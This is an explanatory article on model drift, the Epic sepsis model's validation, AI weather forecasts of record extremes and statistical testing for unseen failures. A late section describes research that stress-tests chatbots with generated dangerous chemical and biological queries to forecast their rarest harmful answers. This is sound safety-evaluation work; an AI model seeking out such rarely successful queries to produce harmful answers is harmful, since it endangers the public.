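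An earlier project, *CheXstray* (2022), found that label-free measures of drift in chest X-rays rose and fell with label-based ones. However, the researchers simulated the drift, so they chose the changes themselves. Kore and colleagues argue more modestly that a hospital can use alarms from input tests to decide when to pay for new labels and test the model again.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

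*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model did find 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated promptly, or 7% of all those who developed sepsis.

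Drift doesn't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after the doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A drift detector couldn't have found this problem because the model had it at launch, so comparing later data with launch data would have shown no change.

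Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the sepsis model's first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Drift occurred in the spring of 2020. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

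| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the only change had been that patients without alerts stayed away, the share would have risen from 9% to 14% by the third week. It reached 21% because the number of alerts also grew by 43%.

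In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the extra alerts spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, who chaired the committee that switched the model off, co-wrote the letter. A change in that relationship would be concept drift, and it is plausible because a fever in April 2020 often meant COVID-19. But the count of alerts didn't measure their accuracy, so it can't show how many of the new ones were false. Switching the model off may still have been right, because nurses in a crowded ward can't follow up twice as many alerts, and the hospital's response to them was designed for bacterial infections.

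The nurses noticed the problem without a drift detector, but a simple one would have worked. A daily chart of the share of patients with alerts, which can be made without knowing their diagnoses, would have shown the share staying between 9% and 10% for nine weeks, then reaching 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported.

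It still produces many false alerts. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. To find one case that will begin within 12 hours, staff have to check 21 to 35 alerts. The score that catches 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't copy another's threshold. The evaluation counts sepsis only in patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts may prompt those orders. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes the wider problem of treatment altering the outcomes that hospitals use for monitoring.

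By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Monitoring in practice

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field based on 87 papers and three workshops, with a focus on generative AI. It lists drift, missing ground truth and the cost of tracking a system over long periods among the main barriers to checking that the system still works. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, whether anyone had recorded its performance at the start, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. The report doesn't offer thresholds of its own. NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, also leaves open how often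 to monitor.

Baselines are especially hard to establish for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a changed answer isn't evidence of drift unless the team knows how much the answers varied before. Often there is also no agreed correct answer to compare them with.

Companies rely on rules of thumb. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and found that engineers typically write rules such as "send an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%". Engineers often record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes, so the next team has to start again. The researchers argue that monitors should use information from outside the model. For example, a calendar of advertising campaigns could show that a fall in the share of visits by younger customers is temporary and that the team can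 wait.

Leest and colleagues proposed tracing such alarms with causal maps, which depend on separating a change in who the customers are from a change in what they do. Suppose younger customers make 10 visits a month and older ones 4, and the younger group shrinks from 50% of customers to 30%. If habits stay the same, the average falls from 7 visits to 5.8, and the new mix of customers explains the whole drop. If the recorded average is 5.0, something else caused the further drop of 0.8, and the team should look for a fault or a change in behaviour. Real systems have many causal links, and the calculation works only if somebody has drawn them correctly.

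Dolin and colleagues found that only about 9% of healthcare AI products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a monitoring plan, according to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. *SMART*, a 2026 template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which the hospital reviews the model every quarter and tests it again if the disease's prevalence rises or falls by more than 10% or the AUC drops below 0.72. A fixed minimum like 0.72 can catch a slow decline that comparisons with the previous quarter could miss when the score drops only a little each time.

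When people can quickly determine the right answer, checking a small random sample of cases can reveal concept drift that input tests can't detect. If experts check 200 cases a month and the model is normally right 95% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 90% would usually show up within a month or two. A lender can't do this, because no expert can tell whether a new borrower will repay.

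Some warnings can come before any harm, because organisations plan many of the changes that cause drift. The checklist by Finlayson and colleagues includes new scanners, new diagnosis codes, updated record software, mergers with other hospitals and changes in how insurers pay. A hospital that knows the date of such a change can check the model's inputs beforehand, or run the model silently for a while and compare its scores with what happens to the patients. This works only for changes that somebody knows about and thinks to report.

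## Why do models fail on rare extreme events?

A drift detector needs many new cases before it can raise an alarm, and a heatwave or hurricane may be over by then. A model helps in such an event only if it is right the first time. Often it isn't, because rare cases barely affect the average error that training reduces, neural networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training data, and a common training objective favors forecasts of the average outcome. Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers disagree about which of these problems is responsible.

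### Rare cases and the average loss

Suppose one day in a thousand is extreme, and a temperature model has an average squared error of 1 on ordinary days and 25 on extreme ones. Its overall average is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 25 ≈ 1.02.

Eliminating every error on the extreme days would lower the overall error by about 2.4%. Reducing errors on ordinary days by 3% would lower it by more, and a training algorithm has plenty of ordinary days to learn from. Test scores hide poor results on extremes for the same reason they hide poor results on small groups. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

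Reweighting extreme cases has the same limits as reweighting under-represented groups, so it can't help with an event that has no examples. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

### Beyond the data

Many neural networks consist of simple units whose output is zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Together these units produce a function made of straight pieces, and training bends this function to fit the data. Beyond the last data point, the function has no more bends, so its final piece continues in a straight line indefinitely.

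*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes this behaviour and includes networks fitted to the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so a network that continued at that slope would predict

9 + 6 × 7 = 51

for x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. The network produces this number in the same way as its good predictions, so nothing in the output warns the user.

In other networks, predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, as *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. A temperature model that behaved this way would forecast closer to the average just when the weather became most unusual.

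*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment that shows the problem in a simple chaotic system, the Lorenz-63 equations. A network trained on all of the system's behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers left part of that behaviour out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

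A physics-based weather model has less trouble with rare extremes because the equations for moving air are the same on a record day as on any other. However, its approximations for processes such as storm cloud formation may work less well in extreme conditions.

### Forecasting the average

Suppose the available evidence gives tomorrow a 90% chance of reaching 30°C and a 10% chance of reaching 45°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. A forecast of f degrees has an expected squared error of

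0.9(f − 30)² + 0.1(f − 45)²,

which is smallest when

f = 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 45 = 31.5.

The expected squared error is 20.25 for a forecast of 31.5°C, 22.5 for 30°C and 202.5 for 45°C. A model trained on squared error will therefore forecast 31.5°C every time these conditions occur and never the 45°C record, even though the record falls on one such day in ten. A model trained on absolute error would instead forecast the median, 30°C.

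More data would not change this, because the model in the example already has the correct odds. The remedy is to use a probabilistic model, which can produce many possible forecasts for tomorrow, called an ensemble. About a tenth of them would reach 45°C.

### Hiding the strongest storms from a model

Since 2022, AI weather models have matched or beaten physics-based forecasts on most standard measures. Developers usually train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Researchers usually compare them with two physics-based systems run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a single high-resolution forecast called HRES and an ensemble called the IFS ensemble. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, but Messori and colleagues note that headline results like this rest largely on averages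 over the whole globe and every day tested.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by hiding strong tropical cyclones from an AI model called FourCastNet. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

- the complete data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
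- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours.

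The models trained on the complete data forecast these storms fairly well, though they consistently underestimated their strength a little. Removing a quarter of the data at random made no difference. But the models trained without strong cyclones from any region barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data, these models forecast that it would weaken.

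In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that it would first weaken, then slowly recover to about Category 3. An emergency planner would have seen a plausible forecast of a moderate hurricane, with no sign of error. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because these models scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and cyclones of Categories 1 and 2. They also forecast the paths of the strongest storms about as well.

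All 25 models had the same training objective, so its tendency to favor average outcomes can't by itself explain why some did much worse. Those models did worse because their training data was missing examples. This result is the clearest evidence that an AI weather model can fail to extrapolate, although it comes from one early model and one type of event.

The models could sometimes learn from strong tropical cyclones in other ocean basins. Models trained without one basin's strong cyclones forecast them much better than models trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, models trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as models trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure was just as low. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones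 draw it from the heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm.

An event can be unprecedented in one region without being new to the model, which may have trained on similar events elsewhere. In 2024 a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as any in the region's training data, and the AI weather model GraphCast forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this success to similar storms from other regions in the training data, and calls the effect translocation.

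### Nearly 250,000 broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for real weather more extreme than the training data, instead of removing storms from that data. For each location and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for 1979–2017. In 2020 alone, the weather over land broke these heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times. These counts are larger than the number of separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places and on several days.

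Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi generally forecast temperature better than HRES, and both they and Huawei's Pangu-Weather forecast wind better. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if each location had a soft cap on its forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

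In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Fischer calls the findings a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who wasn't involved, told Tandon that the AI models were from an older generation. Each produces a single forecast, whereas newer models produce a range of possible outcomes.

### Do growing errors prove that there is a cap?

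A perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out. Suppose that under certain conditions the day's high follows a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. A model that knows this exactly and minimises squared error forecasts 38°C. If the record is 40°C, the average error depends on which days the researcher selects:

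| Days selected | Average shortfall of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 6.6°C |

The shortfall grows with the margin even when the forecast is the best possible single forecast under squared error. A model that can't extrapolate would therefore produce the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues report, but so would one that forecasts the average perfectly.

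Selecting days by their outcome also rewards exaggerated forecasts, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If only the 45°C days are scored in the earlier example, the best strategy is to forecast 45°C every day. Nine in ten of those forecasts would be false alarms, but they wouldn't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added tests that counted false alarms, and HRES did better on those too.

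In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the question by comparing four models, including Microsoft's Aurora, on records set in 2022. They used the same reference data for all four models.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were wrong | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were wrong |
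|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, and Aurora only 0.4 times as often. HRES did best when the researchers scored only the days with records, but worst at longer range under a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

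Biegert and colleagues also applied a method from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) to separate the information in a model's forecasts from its tendency to forecast too high or too low. The method uses the forecasts and outcomes being scored to turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, then scores those probabilities. Under this method, HRES had no consistent lead, and the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather, which had the least.

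Which raw forecast is better therefore depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply may prefer a model that misses fewer heatwaves, while a port that loses millions by closing may prefer one with fewer false alarms. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result from an economic analysis, in which HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap relative to the losses, and an AI model called AIFS was more valuable where protection was expensive.

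### An average against a single run

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the 2020 comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. The AI models estimated the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulated one of them. If a record 45°C had a 10% chance of occurring, a single simulation would show it about one time in ten, but the average would never show it. This helps explain why the AI models forecast too few records.

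It doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the days when records fell. On a day that reaches 45°C, the average forecast of 31.5°C has a squared error of 13.5² ≈ 182. A single run that was simply a random draw from the same odds would be exactly right a tenth of the time and 15 degrees too low otherwise, giving an average squared error of

0.9 × 15² ≈ 203.

This is worse, so HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about those days, forecast extremes too often, or benefited from the choice of reference data. The figures from Biegert and colleagues support the idea that HRES forecast extremes too often for heat, but not for cold or wind, where it forecast about the right number of records.

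Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Exaggerating the probability makes the expected score worse.

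In three-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 IFS runs. Only 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 run, and 11–21% were hotter than every WeatherGen run.

A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records it missed to 9–16%. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, and their Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's.

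### How much depends on the reference data

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so these studies mostly check forecasts against reconstructed weather. Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of HRES, which had also been used to further train the two AI models. When they checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead, much of the AI advantage disappeared, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for record heat three days ahead. The two reference datasets contain 795,818 and 622,799 record cases for 2022, but share only 317,268.

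The AI models again outperformed the IFS ensemble when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test. Their Brier scores for records were 7% and 10% better at three days, and 16% and 19% better at three and a half days. But about half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast in the ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based IFS. The AI models' miss rate is lower, but it may still be too high for a warning system to rely on.

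The records may also have differed less from the AI models' training data than the word "record" suggests. Wessel and colleagues defined them against 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the old records could already have been broken in the training data from 2018 to 2021.

Van Velthoven and colleagues dealt with this by using records from 1979–2021. They tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, and all four still beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records when checked against ERA5. Two days ahead, the improvement for heat was 18–34% on a score that covers both the probability and the severity of a record. The improvement grew to 55–62% for heat at least two standard deviations beyond the old record.

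The second range is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 28 cases were that extreme. The IFS ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI models scored better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's, although scoring only those cases favours a system that predicts extremes too often.

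### Better cyclone tracks, weaker winds

Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, which makes heat one of the easier extremes to forecast. The AI models do less well on wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues also rechecked the single-forecast models on records from 2020. For heat and cold, whether HRES or the AI models had smaller errors depended on the reference data. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with every reference dataset. Among the newer ensembles, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast scored 29% worse than the IFS on wind records two days ahead, while the other three scored 16–19% better. Two of those three lost their advantage in ten-day forecasts of the most extreme winds.

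Chalumeau and colleagues examined 178 tropical cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with usable track forecasts, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the IFS ensemble did. But FGN and the full-size GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too low, while the IFS ensemble's average peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference.

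Accurate track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can handle extremes. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare. Chalumeau and colleagues also included every storm from Category 1 upwards in their test, so many of the storms resembled ones in the training data. Because they chose storms that had formed, their test couldn't measure how often a model would forecast a cyclone that never appeared.

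The weak winds may come partly from the training data. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, so even a model that reproduced it perfectly would forecast storms that were too weak. FGN and GenCast were trained further on HRES data, which has stronger winds, yet the strength of their storms remained closer to ERA5. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original training data still influenced them. If so, teaching the models to extrapolate wouldn't remove the error, because it comes from mismeasured winds in the training data.

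### Which claims survive

Sun and colleagues' central result still holds because their experiment changed only the training data, and it is compatible with the good forecasts of record heat. A heat record in one town may resemble weather elsewhere in the training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from that data. None of these studies repeated the experiment with a probabilistic model, so the newer systems' success on local records doesn't show that they could forecast a kind of storm missing from all their training data. Testing this would require generating such storms or withholding them from training, because the historical record contains so few.

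The 2022 data confirmed Zhang and colleagues' finding that the older AI models forecast too few records. Their title is stronger than the later evidence supports, at least for heat. They also expected probabilistic AI models to face similar difficulties, but on record heat those models have so far done better than the physics-based ensemble. The case for physics-based models remains good for the strongest winds. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat in a single year and accept that AI models may still have limits when extrapolating.

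Forecasting services can combine AI and physics-based models, which Messori and colleagues found often brings large improvements. In one Chinese system, researchers steered a physics-based model towards the large-scale weather patterns predicted by FuXi, an AI model. The combined system kept FuXi's skill at predicting cyclone tracks and the physics-based model's skill at predicting cyclone strength and heavy rain.

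## How can a system be tested for events that have not happened yet?

Forecasters can check weather models against record-breaking weather that has already happened. Developers of driverless cars or chatbots often have no such cases, because the worst failure hasn't occurred in any test. They can still work out how much they can conclude from tests with no failures, extrapolate from near misses, or simulate the missing events.

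### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

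p ≈ 3/n.

If no failure occurs in n trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. A chatbot that passes 1,000 safety tests could therefore still fail about once in every 333 questions. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times a day if it answered a million questions daily.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

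3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is a lower bound, because one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and at the human rate about 96 people would die in the process.

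Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive 275 million miles before launch. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven that far after launch. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and at over 4 million miles a week, its fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

This doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, and says its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figures for crashes that caused a serious injury or a death imply about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers on similar streets. That is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes, but anywhere from none to all three of those crashes could have been fatal. The upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.9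 if all three were.

The rule of three also assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. Waymo's total combines many software versions, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The cities in its comparison get little or no snow, so the miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A record of trials without failure does not distinguish near misses from easy successes. A flood that stops ten centimetres below the top of a levee counts the same as a dry summer. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset, takes into account how high the water rose.

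An engineer chooses a high threshold u and records how far each flood exceeds it. For many kinds of data, if the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, sets the typical size of an excess. The shape, ξ, sets how quickly larger excesses become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), so each extra metre reduces the probability by the same factor. When ξ is negative, floods cannot exceed u − σ/ξ. When ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly than when ξ is zero, so enormous floods are rare but not negligible.

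Suppose a river rises above 3 metres twice a year on average, and σ is half a metre. The table shows the level it would exceed, on average, once in each period.

| Shape ξ | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.1 m | 4.6 m | 5.0 m |
| 0 | 4.5 m | 5.6 m | 6.8 m |
| 0.2 | 5.1 m | 7.7 m | 11.9 m |

Twenty-five years of records would contain about 50 excesses, so an estimate of ξ would have a standard error of about 0.14. An engineer who estimates that ξ is zero therefore can't rule out either of the other two rows. Those two rows differ by one metre at the 10-year level, which the records cover, and by almost seven metres at the 1,000-year level.

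*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of extrapolation against a known answer. The researchers simulated 50,000 summers with a simplified climate model, then fitted the formula to 100 separate samples of 400 summers each. The range of estimates included the true frequency of extreme heatwaves, but the estimates depended so heavily on which summers were in the sample that the researchers considered them unreliable.

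A longer record helps with this problem, unless the largest events have a different cause from the smaller ones. If a river's ordinary floods come from melting snow and its worst flood would come from a hurricane, 25 years of snowmelt records can't be used to estimate the hurricane flood. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, so excesses recorded before a dam is built upstream are a poor guide to later ones. The engineer can't get more data simply by lowering the threshold, because the formula may not fit ordinary high water.

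### Forecasting a chatbot's worst response

Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users then send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict some of the rare behaviors that such tests miss. A model may refuse two harmful requests in a test, yet have a one-in-a-million chance of answering the first and a one-in-a-hundred chance of answering the second. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use it to measure how close the model came to answering.

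Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
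4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line corresponds to a shape parameter of ξ = 0 and implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The factor is then 0.75, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or 1 in 2,400, for 100,000.

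To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, since the average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

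Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

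The worst query isn't the only concern, because small risks add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 95%.

The main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This is doubtful for people seeking harmful answers, because they change their wording when a model refuses. The experiments also covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes the line stays straight far beyond the tested range.

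Later work has extended the method without removing this assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made forecasts for unseen queries, but all 7,725 queries in the experiment were paraphrases of 309 requests, so the unseen ones were probably more familiar than new user requests would be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that a small test gives a better forecast of their worst behaviour. It points out that safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail, in which case the forecast may still be too low.

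### Making extremes in a simulator

Extrapolation gives a number but no example of the event, so an emergency planner can't see how it would unfold. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created such examples by altering simulations of real hurricanes. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned component. It can calculate how a small change to today's weather would affect a storm two days later, so the researchers knew which way to adjust the starting weather. They adjusted it 1,000 times to lower the air pressure at a chosen point on the American coast, while penalizing large changes.

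The researchers began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. The altered Fiona turned sharply west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. It also became stronger than Sandy, with its central pressure falling to 919 hectopascals compared with Sandy's 940. Four other hurricanes also became stronger than Sandy when they were altered in the same way. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes to Fiona's starting weather came close to producing such a storm, so a planner who relied on random changes would probably never have seen one.

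The method doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. The altered Fiona merged with a mass of air about as cold as the record for that time of year at nearby weather stations, which suggests that such a storm would be very rare. The model's grid is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. It gave the unaltered Fiona a pressure of 976 to 990 hectopascals, but the actual pressure was about 930 to 935. The altered storm is therefore better evidence of a possible track than of a possible strength.

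Lancelin and colleagues developed a way to obtain both examples of extreme heatwaves and their probabilities. They started 400 simulations of a summer in the physics-based climate model. At regular intervals, a fast AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The algorithm copied these, with small changes so that the copies would diverge, and stopped many of the others. It kept the probabilities correct by giving each copy less weight. For example, if it makes ten copies of a simulation, each counts as a tenth of a simulation. If 20 such copies end in a record heatwave, they count as 2 of the original 400, or 0.5%.

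With 400 simulations, the method matched the frequencies from the full set of 50,000, even for the rarest heatwaves. The same number of ordinary simulations was accurate only for heatwaves that occur at least once every 50 years or so. For the rarest events, the new method needed up to about 100 times less computation than ordinary simulation, although for France one measure showed a reduction of only 10 to 25 times. The AI model was accurate enough to choose which simulations to continue, but when the researchers used it instead of the physics-based model to simulate the summers, it got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves that occur once a decade.

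### Does a simulator share its makers' blind spots?

A simulator can produce only what its equations and scenarios allow. Lancelin and colleagues showed that their method finds the right frequencies for the simulated climate, but they say they didn't test whether that climate matches the real one. More simulator runs wouldn't answer that question, just as data on more loans from the same five years wouldn't help a lender prepare for a crash.

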